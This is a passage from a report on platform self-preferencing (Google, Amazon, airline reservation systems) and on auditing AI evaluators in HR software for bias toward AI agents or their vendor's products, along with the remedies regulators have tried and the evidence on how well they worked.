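| Amazon, US | Alleged bias in search and penalties for lower prices elsewhere | Lower prices and more choice | Awaiting trial |
| Kakao Mobility | Dispatch rules that gave affiliates more calls | Acceptance rates help passengers find taxis | Accepted no finding of discrimination; Supreme Court appeal pending |
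| Coupang | Adjusted rankings and employee reviews | Rankings follow consumers' preferences | No judgment at the June 2026 hearing |
| Meta AI | Exclusion of other assistants, then a fee | Strain on the system; other routes to users | Free access ordered provisionally; investigation open |

The evidence of unequal rules did most to defeat Google's quality defense. Traffic data showed how much those rules mattered, but rivals could also have lost traffic because Google's product was better. Proof of intent mattered less, because the finding of abuse depended on the conduct, the market and the potential effects. The General Court did take into account that Google had acted intentionally when it confirmed the fine.

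No company has won a final judgment that higher quality justifies favoring its own service. The most successful defense so far is Kakao's, which relied on a criterion that could apply to every driver. Google won part of its case because the authority had not proved harm in a particular market. Amazon avoided a ruling in the EU case by changing its rules.

A language model's trained bias may be harder to prove than Google's conduct, because there may be no written rule for treating its maker's products differently. A label swap, which changes only the name attached to a piece of work, could show whether the model judges the work by its origin or its content. In the EU, an authority would still have to prove that the company is dominant and that its conduct could harm competition.

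## How to detect self-preferencing, with a worked audit

Outside researchers usually see only a company's rankings, in which its own product may come first because it is the best one. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, describe a platform that ranks products by an index:

index = a × ln(price) + b × quality + ψ × own

Here "own" is 1 for the platform's products and 0 for everyone else's. Quality means how much buyers like a product at its price, regardless of where it appears on the page. Price counts separately because sellers earn more from expensive products. If ψ is above zero, the platform ranks its own products higher than the interests of buyers and sellers justify. An auditor wants to estimate ψ but cannot observe quality directly.

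### Comparing ranks of similar products

The most direct method is to compare products that look equally good. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) does this with search data from frequent shoppers recruited to install a browser extension. The extension recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by 184 people.

Within the same search, Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appeared 6.2 positions higher than other products. Part of this advantage was justified, because they tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. After Farronato and colleagues adjusted for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how well the product's title matched the search, the gap fell to 3.8 positions. Sponsored products gained 6.6 positions, so Amazon's brands got more than half the boost of sponsorship.

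Other researchers have found both smaller and larger gaps. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, found that Amazon's products had a 4.9% visibility advantage in one sample but no significant advantage in seven others. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found an advantage of 24 positions across 8.2 million listings from 22 of Amazon's national websites. His lists of results were about twice as long as those of Farronato and colleagues, which explains part of the difference. He also adjusted for fewer characteristics.

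### Quality that the researcher cannot see

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that researchers make this kind of comparison in nearly every field that studies discrimination, usually on the assumption that they have measured everything relevant. If they haven't, the estimate mixes two things:

measured advantage = favoritism + advantage from unmeasured quality

Reimers and Waldfogel simulated markets of 50 products to see how much hidden differences in quality matter. In one simulation, the platform strongly favored its own products, which had no hidden advantage in quality. In another, it favored nobody, but its products were better in ways the researcher couldn't see. The platform's products had an average rank of 14 in both. Across all the simulations, comparing similar products gave the right answer 78% of the time, but when there was no bias, it gave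 the right answer only 13% of the time. The simulations included many cases with large hidden differences in quality, so these percentages are not estimates of the method's accuracy on real platforms.

Hidden quality does seem to matter on Amazon. Farronato and colleagues could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and a search engine might reasonably use that information. In a later field experiment, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025), they used the browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from some shoppers. They estimated from people's choices that shoppers would be slightly worse off if Amazon moved its brands down to the positions that their visible characteristics justify, because a substantial group of shoppers like Amazon's brands more than those characteristics suggest. Fradkin became an Amazon employee in August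 2025, after completing the research.

Waldfogel partly avoids the problem by looking for sudden changes. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which forbids it from ranking its own products more favorably than similar ones. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's products dropped abruptly from about 30 positions to 20, while other major brands kept their positions. A product's hidden appeal probably changes slowly, so about 10 of the 30 positions seem to come from something Amazon controlled. The method cannot explain the other 20 or show that the EU's decision caused the drop, which also appeared outside Europe and followed a US lawsuit against Amazon.

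When Waldfogel followed the same product in the same search, it fell by only about two places. Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared in the results at all. An auditor who checks only the order of the displayed options would miss most of an effect like this.

Auditors could use the same approach on an AI evaluator by saving a set of comparisons and repeating them whenever the vendor changes the model or its instructions. If the files are identical, their quality cannot explain a change in the evaluator's choices.

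### Comparing recommendation networks

Another approach is to compare two sets of recommendations from the same company, one of which the company has less reason to bias. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) did this for 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries on Amazon's Indian website. Each product page had a list of items that other customers had viewed and a list of sponsored products. The researchers built a network from each type of list, with a link from product A to product B if A's page recommended B. The table shows how many other pages recommended the average product.

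| Product | Customers also viewed | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other companies' batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other companies' backpacks | 34 | 52 |

Dash and colleagues also adjusted for ratings, popularity and differences between sellers. They estimated that an Amazon battery got 2.6 times as many links as a comparable battery in the first network and 15 times as many in the sponsored one. Amazon's backpacks got 17% fewer links than comparable backpacks in the first network and about twice as many in the sponsored one.

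This method doesn't require measuring what each product deserves, but it assumes the first list is unbiased. If Amazon had already promoted its batteries, customers would have viewed them more often, and that list would include some of the favoritism. The sponsored list also depends on who advertises. More than half of other companies' products had no sponsored links, perhaps because their sellers didn't buy any. The comparison therefore shows that Amazon promoted its own products heavily, but not that it treated competing advertisers unfairly.

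For an HR assistant, the baseline could be the same language model without the vendor's instructions. Comparing the two sets of recommendations would show the effect of those instructions, but not any preference the model had acquired in training, because both sets would contain it.

### Testing for bias with later results

An outcome test compares how well the chosen options perform later. The economist Gary Becker proposed it for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank applies the same standard to everyone, accepted minority applicants should repay as often as accepted white applicants. If the minority applicants repay more often, the bank has probably held them to a higher standard.

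Reimers and Waldfogel applied this idea to Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, a page that promotes about 50 e-books a day in ranked order, including some published by Amazon. If the order reflected only how appealing the books were, two books with the same rank and price should sell about equally well, whoever published them. Amazon's books sold 50% less, so Amazon had ranked them higher than their sales justified.

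The measured bias depended heavily on the method. It was about 5 positions when the researchers compared similar books, but 24 or 43, depending on the model, when they used sales. The sales figures were estimates and may not have accurately counted borrowing through Amazon's subscription service.

On Spotify, the two methods disagreed about the direction of the bias. The major record labels own part of Spotify, so Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether its lists of new music favored their songs. Major-label songs ranked 1.2 positions higher than similar independent songs, which suggests favoritism. But at the same rank, major-label songs attracted about 44% more streams, which suggests that Spotify ranked them too low. In the simulations, the outcome test was right 98% of the time, and in the few cases where it erred, it missed a small bias. But it assumes that a better position increases sales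 equally for both kinds of product.

### When clear-cut cases mislead an outcome test

Outcome tests can fail when a decision-maker either accepts or rejects people. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example about police searches. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones, and they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. They will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. An outcome test would indicate that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

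The test fails because it averages over everyone the police searched, including people far above the threshold, when only cases close to the threshold show where it is. Simoiu and colleagues also construct two situations with identical search rates and success rates but opposite biases, so even unlimited data on those rates alone could not distinguish them. They instead estimate the thresholds with a statistical model, which they applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina.

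If the decision-maker gives each person a score, an auditor can examine the cases near the cutoff. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, did this while working at LinkedIn. They studied an old version of a system that told members who scored above a cutoff about new jobs. Men just above the cutoff got better results than women with similar scores, where a good result meant applying for the job and attracting a recruiter's attention. The system had therefore underrated men relative to women. Correcting this would have improved results by almost 1% without sending more notifications.

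But the outcome included recruiters' attention. If recruiters favored men, men would have had better results even with a system that judged everyone's qualifications correctly. An HR vendor would face the same difficulty if it measured success by managers' ratings and the managers disliked working with AI agents. A safer measure would be whether a customer has to write in again about the same problem.

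Clear-cut cases could also hide a bias toward AI labor. Suppose an HR assistant scores people and AI agents for each support task and approves those that score at least 70. The table gives invented results.

| Approved tasks | Done by AI agents | Solved | Done by employees | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 70 to 75 | 500 | 76% | 500 | 84% |
| Score above 75 | 4,500 | 92% | 500 | 92% |
| All | 5,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 88% |

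Near the cutoff, the employees' success rate was 8 percentage points higher than the agents', which means that the assistant had overrated the agents or underrated the employees. But most of the agents' tasks were easy, so they solved a slightly larger share overall, and a simple outcome test would wrongly suggest that the assistant had held them to a higher standard. The Kindle test largely avoids this problem because it compares books at the same rank.

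An employer could learn how rejected candidates would have performed by randomly assigning some of the tasks near the cutoff. This would do little harm, because the assistant rates the options in these cases about equally.

### Tests for AI evaluators

An auditor of a language model can change one detail of a file and leave everything else the same, because the model will judge whatever file it receives. Researchers studying Amazon cannot isolate the effect of a product's publisher this way. Each test in the table isolates a different kind of favoritism.

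| Test | What changes | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label swap: employee or AI | Who is said to have done the work | Favor toward AI labor | The label may carry relevant information |
| Label swap: agent's maker | Which company is said to sell the agent | Vendor bias | The model may not know who made it |
| Style rewrite | The wording, with the facts fixed | AI–AI bias or self-preference bias | Rewriting can make the facts clearer |
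| Control model | Which model does the judging | Preferences that unaffiliated models don't share | The models differ in other ways too |
| Blind human judges | Who does the judging | Whether people also find the preferred text better | People may judge future performance badly |
| Later performance | Nothing; the auditor tracks results | Overrating, whatever its cause | Slow, and clear-cut cases can mislead |
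| Test in the deployed app | The instructions and data around the model | Favor that the vendor's product adds | Does not show which part of the product is responsible |

The wording of a label matters. Bo and colleagues found that models expressed more trust in an "expert algorithm" than in an "algorithm". An auditor should therefore use the vendor product's own wording, then repeat the test with a few alternatives.

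A style rewrite can separate AI–AI bias from self-preference bias if several models do the rewriting. Suppose the vendor's model and two others each rewrite an employee's self-assessment without changing the facts. If the vendor's model prefers all three versions to the original by about the same amount, it has an AI–AI bias. If it prefers only its own version, it has a self-preference bias. Blind human judges who know the job and are given the same criteria as the model can then check whether the rewritten versions are better.

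A model from another AI company can serve as a control for vendor bias, as in the coding experiments by Catal and colleagues. But it may have its own stake in AI labor and share a general preference for AI agents. A label swap is the better test for that preference.

Auditors can test the deployed app by creating accounts and submitting files, or by recruiting real users. Managers could install a browser extension like the one Farronato and colleagues gave to Amazon shoppers. The extension would capture answers that depend on the employer's own data, although few employers would allow it without strict confidentiality rules.

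An auditor could also adapt the 2025 experiment on Amazon, which hid products, to find out who loses when an assistant favors its vendor's agent. The auditor would remove that agent from the list and see whether the assistant then chose a competitor's agent or the employee.

### A worked audit

Suppose an employer wants to know whether the model in its HR software favors AI labor. The software's vendor also sells an AI agent for customer support. An auditor prepares 800 pairs of performance files, matched on requests solved, response times and customer ratings, and removes anything that reveals whether a person or an AI did the work. For each pair, one coin toss decides which file is labeled "AI agent" and which is labeled "employee", and a second toss decides which file comes first. The vendor's model judges 400 pairs, and a control model judges the other 400.

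The vendor's model prefers the file labeled "AI agent" in 232 of its 400 pairs, or 58%. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary by chance if the auditor repeated the test, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 53% to 63%. A model that ignored the labels would choose each one about half the time. Since 50% is outside the interval, the label affected the model's choices. This holds even if the auditor matched the files imperfectly, because the better file in each pair was equally likely to get either label.

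The label lowers an employee's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 42%, so at least 16% of the choices must depend on it. If the model chose the AI because of its label in 16% of the pairs, and chose by content in the other 84%, splitting those evenly, it would choose the AI in 16% + 42% = 58% of all pairs.

The vendor might reply that the label is relevant, because an AI agent can work at night and costs less. The auditor can test this by stating the same hours and cost in both files. If the preference remains, it is much harder to defend.

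The control model prefers the file labeled "AI agent" in 216 of its 400 pairs, or 54%, with an interval from about 49% to 59%. This interval includes 50%, while the one for the vendor's model does not. It would be easy to conclude that only the vendor's model is biased, and that it must therefore be favoring its maker's business. But the auditor has to test the gap between the models directly. The standard error of the 4-point gap is

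√(0.58 × 0.42 / 400 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the two models may have the same preference, or the vendor's model may favor AI considerably more. The audit found a label effect, but it neither established nor ruled out vendor bias.

The audit was too small to answer the second question. If the true gap were 4 points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Auditors usually want a chance of at least 80%, which they call 80% power. The number of pairs needed for each model is

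(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting a gap half as large would require roughly four times as many pairs.

Even with 2,400 pairs per model, a gap would show only that the vendor's model favors AI labor more than the control does, and the models might differ for reasons unrelated to who made them. To test for vendor bias more directly, the auditor would also vary the name of the agent's maker and check whether the name affects judgments more in the vendor's model than in the control. This design has four groups of pairs instead of two, and each group would need about 4,800 pairs to detect a 4-point effect.

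### Getting more from fewer files

The auditor can reduce these numbers by giving both models the same pairs with the same labels, because many differences between the files affect both models and cancel out. If the models' choices have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 pairs are enough to detect the 4-point gap.

Showing each pair twice, with the labels reversed the second time, can help even more. A model that judges only by content will choose the same file both times, so the auditor can see which choices depend on the label. In the best case, where each model always answers the same question in the same way and the label never works against the AI, about 255 pairs per model would be enough. Real models are less consistent, so the auditor would need a small pilot test to estimate how many pairs to use.

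Repeating the same question helps much less than adding new pairs. Suppose the auditor asks about each of 400 pairs five times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.8. The 2,000 answers contain about as much information as 476 separate pairs. An auditor who treated them as 2,000 independent results would report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

The auditor should also decide on the main test in advance. If the employer asks for separate results for 20 occupations, on average one will look significant by chance even if the model has no bias.

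### Extending the audit to writing and the finished product

The 58% result comes from files in a neutral style, so it doesn't measure any preference for machine-written text. A further test could have the vendor's model rewrite the file labeled "AI agent" and leave the other file in an employee's own words, with the same facts in both. Suppose the model now preferred the AI's file 70% of the time. If the two effects add up, the label accounts for 8 of the 20 points above 50% and the writing for the other 12, so removing the label would remove less than half of the preference.

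The auditor should also run the test in the HR software. If the rate there is 66% instead of 58%, something in the software is probably adding to the model's preference. It could be an instruction from the vendor, a different version of the model, or extra data about the agent. The auditor can measure the difference from outside the software but needs access to its internals to find the cause.

### What an auditor needs access to

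Reimers and Waldfogel say that a full analysis of a platform requires data on its rankings, sales and product characteristics, and evidence of how rank affects purchases. Outsiders can rarely get all of these, but regulators easily could. EU law gives approved researchers some access to data from very large platforms, though it is unclear whether that covers research on self-preferencing. Whoever appoints the auditor of an AI evaluator would need to secure five kinds of access.

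The auditor needs logs of every option the system considered, including those it never showed. The logs should include the options' scores and order, the user's choice and the later result. Without the scores, the auditor cannot find the cases near the cutoff. Yu and Saint-Jacques point out that companies usually store outcomes anyway, to train future models. Dash and colleagues had no record of what shoppers clicked on, so they simulated how people move between products.

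**System prompts** show whether the vendor told the model to promote certain options, and which name and company it gave the model. The auditor needs current and past versions, since a vendor can delete an instruction before an audit.

**Model versions.** An audit's results may no longer hold if the vendor has since replaced the model that the auditor tested. Recording exact version names and dates shows which model the results apply to and lets the auditor compare recommendations before and after an update.

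**Routing rules.** Some products send different requests to different models, for example to save money on simple ones. Suppose the vendor sends only 10% of comparisons to the model in the worked audit and the rest to a smaller model that prefers the AI label 66% of the time. The rate across the whole product is then about 65%, compared with 58% for the audited model.

**Commercial terms.** To test for favoritism, the auditor has to know which options the vendor profits from, including any it doesn't own. An HR vendor might earn a commission on another company's agent, or a hosting fee whenever a customer uses it. An auditor who tested only for favoritism toward the vendor's own agent would count the other company's agent as a neutral competitor and could underestimate the bias.

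Even when an auditor has access to a system, others may be unable to check the findings. In their published audit of LinkedIn's systems, Yu and Saint-Jacques withheld the size of the gap between men and women and the change in the number of notifications each group would receive, so readers can learn the direction of the bias but not how many people it affected.

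## Remedies and how well they have worked

Governments have tried to correct favoritism with neutral ranking rules, equal access to the best positions, disclosure, and bans on companies judging what they also sell. They designed these remedies for companies that profit from steering customers, so the remedies may not remove a preference that a language model acquired in training.

### Neutral screens for airline tickets

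In the early 1980s, most US travel agents booked flights through reservation systems that airlines owned. The two largest were American's Sabre and United's Apollo. Each screen showed only a few flights, and agents made most of their bookings from the first screen, about half of them from its first line. The owners put their own flights there. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that the competitive reason for building Sabre was the extra market share from this preferential display.

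In 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, banned airline-owned reservation systems from ordering flights by any factor directly or indirectly related to the airline's identity. It also required each system to charge every airline the same booking fee. The owners could still choose the ranking criteria, as long as they applied them consistently.

Airlines soon found ways to use the criteria. Systems often listed connections on one airline above connections between two, so pairs of airlines began code-sharing, in which one airline sells the other's flight under its own code, to have their connections counted as single-airline trips. A flight with two codes could also appear twice and push competitors onto the next screen. Some of the steering moved off the screen, as airlines paid travel agents bonuses for more bookings. Equal fees helped less than they might seem to,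 because an airline that owned a system paid the fee to itself.

The owners also kept advantages unrelated to listing order, such as faster and more reliable booking of their own flights. In 1992, the Department of Transportation, which had taken over the rules, required them to offer competitors the same functions.

The department let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on biased displays that July. By then, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and travelers were booking more flights online. The conflict of interest behind the rules had largely disappeared, so their end is not evidence that they failed. In 2016, the department adopted a narrower rule that prohibits sellers from biasing flight displays without disclosing it.

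A similar rule for HR software would stop an assistant from ranking options by an AI agent's maker or by the vendor's profit. But the vendor could still rank by response time, which would put its agent above any employee, or list one agent under several names.

### Article 6(5) and Google Search

The EU's Digital Markets Act contains a modern neutral-ranking rule for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the European Commission designates under the act. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own services and products more favorably than similar ones from other companies, and requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" for ranking. As Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026) note in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, the act's definition of ranking covers the prominence that virtual assistants give to goods or services, even when they present only one result.

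The European Commission opened a case against Google in March 2024 and decided it on July 23, 2026. *Case DMA.100193* (2026) finds that Google favored its own services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. Google said the measures it introduced in March 2024 already complied, and it had made no further changes to them.

The decision is easier to reach than a finding of abuse under competition law. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search*, the Commission had to show that Google displayed a separate service of its own in or beside the search results, that other companies offered similar services there, and that Google gave its own more prominence, but it did not have to prove harm. It decided whether services were similar by looking at what they do, without asking whether users would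 switch between them. It also rejected the common arrangement in which competitors must become Google's business partners to get equal prominence, because they are then supplying Google's service instead of competing with it.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) puts the fine for self-preferencing at €460 million. The rest concerned Google's app store. By the turnover figures in the decision, €460 million is less than half a day's revenue for Google's parent company. Further penalties are a more serious threat, because the Commission can impose up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €49 million, for each day Google fails to comply.

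Google could comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence it gives its own. On September 8, 2026, it introduced a new layout in Europe. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a layout with one specialized search engine at the top, two more below it with less detail, and then a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants without features such as live prices. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

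Google says the changes make search worse and help online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. An unnamed Google official called the result the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind this warning come from Google. The claim is plausible because the changes removed live prices, which are useful, but Google chose which features to remove. Google left search outside the EU unchanged, so researchers could test the claim by comparing how often users inside and outside the EU repeat a search or return quickly from a result.

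It is too early to judge the remedy. In July, the Commission described the changes Google was then testing as "substantial progress", which is weaker than a finding of compliance. *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), published by the European railway association CER on the day of the decision, describes how compliance will work in practice as unresolved. The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's AI-written search answers, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how its principles apply to them. The best evidence that such a rule can change rankings is still the drop Waldfogel found in Amazon's ranking advantage, though something else may have caused it.

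For an HR assistant, equal prominence would mean showing the same kinds of figures for every AI agent, in the same format. That would help competing vendors but not necessarily the support worker. A manager who sees detailed records for five agents but only a job title for the worker can compare the agents fairly with one another but not with the worker.

### Google's auction for shopping boxes

In its earlier shopping case, Google chose to sell competitors ad space in its shopping box. Search Engine Land's *CSEs will compete head-on with Google Shopping in EU search results* (2017) reports that comparison shopping services could bid for these ads from September 27, 2017, and that Google Shopping would bid against them as a separate business unit.

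The auction put competitors in the shopping box. Hyman and colleagues searched for popular brands of 12 household products in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and in the United States, where the EU's order did not apply. In Europe, 87% of the shopping boxes that appeared included at least one competitor. In boxes with ads from both Google and competitors, Google supplied 49% of the ads. Google supplied all the ads in the US boxes.

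But most of the ads that competitors place link directly to a store, not to the competitor's own website. According to PPC Land, the Commission found in its 2026 decision that ads leading to a comparison site fill an insignificant fraction of the places. A comparison service that places a store's ad earns a fee, but it gains no visitors who might compare other products or come back later. Losing such visitors was the central harm in the original case.

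The evidence on traffic is consistent with this, though much of it comes from interested parties. Hyman and colleagues cite a claim from 2020 that less than 1% of the traffic through Google Shopping went to competing comparison services. *Google's (Non-) Compliance* (2020), a study by the law firm Hausfeld, used data from 25 comparison services, which stood to gain if regulators found that the remedy had failed. Search Engine Land's *Google EU shopping rivals complain antitrust remedies aren't working* (2018) cites the chief executive of Kelkoo, a comparison service, as saying that its revenue from general search traffic fell by 62% in 2017. The auction began only in late September that year, so it can't explain most of the drop, but it evidently didn't reverse the decline quickly.

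Part of the problem is that Google receives the winning bids, including its own. Suppose a store pays 50 cents for each visitor, and a comparison service needs to bid 45 cents to win a place. A competitor that wins keeps 5 cents, but if Google Shopping wins, Google keeps all 50 because it pays the 45 cents to itself. In an open letter quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site, competitors objected that they had to bid away most of their profits while Google's bids were "meaningless internal accounting". Making Google Shopping cover its bids from its own revenue would prevent it from overbidding, but Google would still collect the 45 cents.

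In March 2019, the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, called developments under the auction remedy "positive", according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. That November, she said the remedy did not appear to be working, as MacLeod (2019) reports in *EU's antitrust chief says Google's shopping remedy not working*. Google's *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe* says the system works for shoppers and sellers. That can be true even if the auction does little for comparison services, because stores' ads appear whichever service places them.

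Sweden's Patent and Market Court has since found that Google's 2017 changes never ended the abuse, rejecting Google's claim that it stopped that September, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 950 million pounds as court finds shopping abuse never stopped*. The court's *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026) announces damages of about 14.3 billion kronor (€1.3 billion) before interest, for almost 15 years of harm in the United Kingdom and just over ten in Sweden and Denmark. PriceRunner, a comparison service, had asked for more than four times as much. Such damages can compensate a company that survives long enough to sue, but they come too late to restore competition in the years they cover.

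An auction for places in an HR assistant's recommendations would favor the agent whose maker could pay the most, and the support worker couldn't bid.

### Layout, labels and a second offer

A competitor can appear on a search page and still get few visitors, depending on the layout. Hyman and colleagues showed people simulated search pages and recorded their first clicks. Each row of the table gives the shares of people who clicked on Google's shopping service and on a competitor's.

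| Version of the page | Google's service | Competitor's service |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping box with pictures and prices | 23.1% | Not shown |
| Similar box under the invented name Netcompare | Not shown | 21.1% |
| Plain links, with a competitor first | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Split box, Google on the left and Kelkoo on the right | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Split box, Kelkoo on the left and Google on the right | 8.6% | 15.7% |

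Pictures and prices affected clicks far more than the name on the box did. Moving Kelkoo to the left side also raised its share of the clicks on the two services from 44% to 65%. These are first clicks on simulated pages, so they don't show which services people would have ended up using. The study is an unfinished draft, and Fairsearch, a group that Google's competitors formed, paid for part of the research.

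The results suggest that counting the competitors on a page can overstate a remedy's success. When Hyman and colleagues searched for flights, hotels and restaurants, 98% of the European pages had both a Google unit and a box of competing services. But in France, the competitors' box for flights showed only names and logos, while Google's unit showed airlines, prices and a form for choosing dates.

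Amazon's 2022 commitments to the Commission tried to solve a similar problem by adding a second featured offer. After competitors and sellers commented, Amazon agreed to make the second offer more prominent and to review its presentation if too few shoppers noticed it. This design is sensible because it includes shoppers' attention in the test of whether the remedy works. But no published study appears to have measured how many sales moved to the second offer or whether independent sellers gained from it.

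For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent is a rule that the assistant must always show the best option of another kind alongside its recommendation. If it recommends its vendor's agent, it would also have to show the strongest employee, using the same measures and the same level of detail. The coding experiments of Catal and colleagues suggest that being listed at all can make a large difference, even in last place.

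### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort and lets the adviser keep its business. But in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that it can make advice worse. Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, others when it was high.

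Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for getting students to guess high suggested about $20 when the students didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. The students discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess was about $14 with unconflicted advisers, $17 with an undisclosed conflict and $18 with a disclosed one. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel entitled to give biased advice once they have warned the other person.

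Later experiments confirmed that disclosure can backfire but also found conditions in which it does not. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure yet felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) states its result in its title. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. The harm in the coin experiment may therefore depend on advisers being unable to avoid their conflicts, whereas a company that sets its own commissions can avoid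 them.

These experiments can't show how disclosure would work with an AI evaluator. A manager probably worries less about offending a program than a person, but may also skip a notice that appears with every answer. Changing the name on Google's shopping box barely affected clicks, which suggests that a vendor's name alone won't make many people cautious. The effect on the model also needs testing, because an instruction to disclose a sponsor reveals that there is one, which could change the model's recommendations.

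Most disclosures omit the size of the bias. In the coin experiment, the students knew which way their advisers leaned but not how far. A manager who is told only that the HR vendor sells one of the agents has the same problem. The notice would be more useful if it included a measured rate, for example that the assistant chose the option labeled as AI 58% of the time in tests with identical records.

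### Separating the judge from the seller

Structural separation bars whoever judges or ranks something from also selling it. A weaker version limits what else the judge may sell. The best-studied example is auditing, in which accounting firms check companies' financial statements. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Auditors can still sell tax services to a client if its audit committee approves, and they can consult for companies they don't audit.

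The evidence that consulting had corrupted audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors paid large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Such a warning puts the auditor's relationship with the client at risk, so it is a good test of independence. Auditors may have avoided favoring these clients because lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost them more than a client's fees.

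In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no consistent link between these corrections and two of the services that Congress banned, financial software design and internal auditing. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because tax work taught the auditors more about the business. Lennox (2016) found that audit quality did not improve when US regulators restricted some of these tax services (*Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?*). Separation can therefore have a drawback, because the judge loses knowledge it gained from the other work.

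These studies do not settle the case for separation. They cover large public companies whose auditors faced lawsuits, whereas an HR vendor faces much less risk if its assistant wrongly recommends an agent. The audit rules also left one conflict in place, because the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

A separation rule for HR software would have to define what counts as selling an agent. If it covered only a vendor's own agents, the vendor could stop making agents and instead take commissions from other companies that make them, charge those companies for hosting, or invest in them. A broader rule would remove more of the conflict of interest, but employers would lose the convenience of managing people and agents in one system, and the vendor would know less about how the agents work.

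### Human review of AI recommendations

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Human review protects workers only if the reviewer notices a biased recommendation and overrules it.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored candidates of one race, participants favored them too, up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced. Taking a test of their unconscious associations first made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes.

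The participants were not recruiters responsible for a real hire, and the bias was racial. People might be quicker to question a recommendation to replace a colleague with software, particularly if they know her work. But participants mostly followed the AI even though racial bias in hiring is widely known and illegal. A slight bias toward AI agents would be harder to recognize.

Professional experience may not stop people from relying too heavily on AI, according to *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022). In the experiment, 181 recruiters reviewed résumés with the help of AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those who knew theirs was less reliable. Improving an assistant could therefore make reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors.

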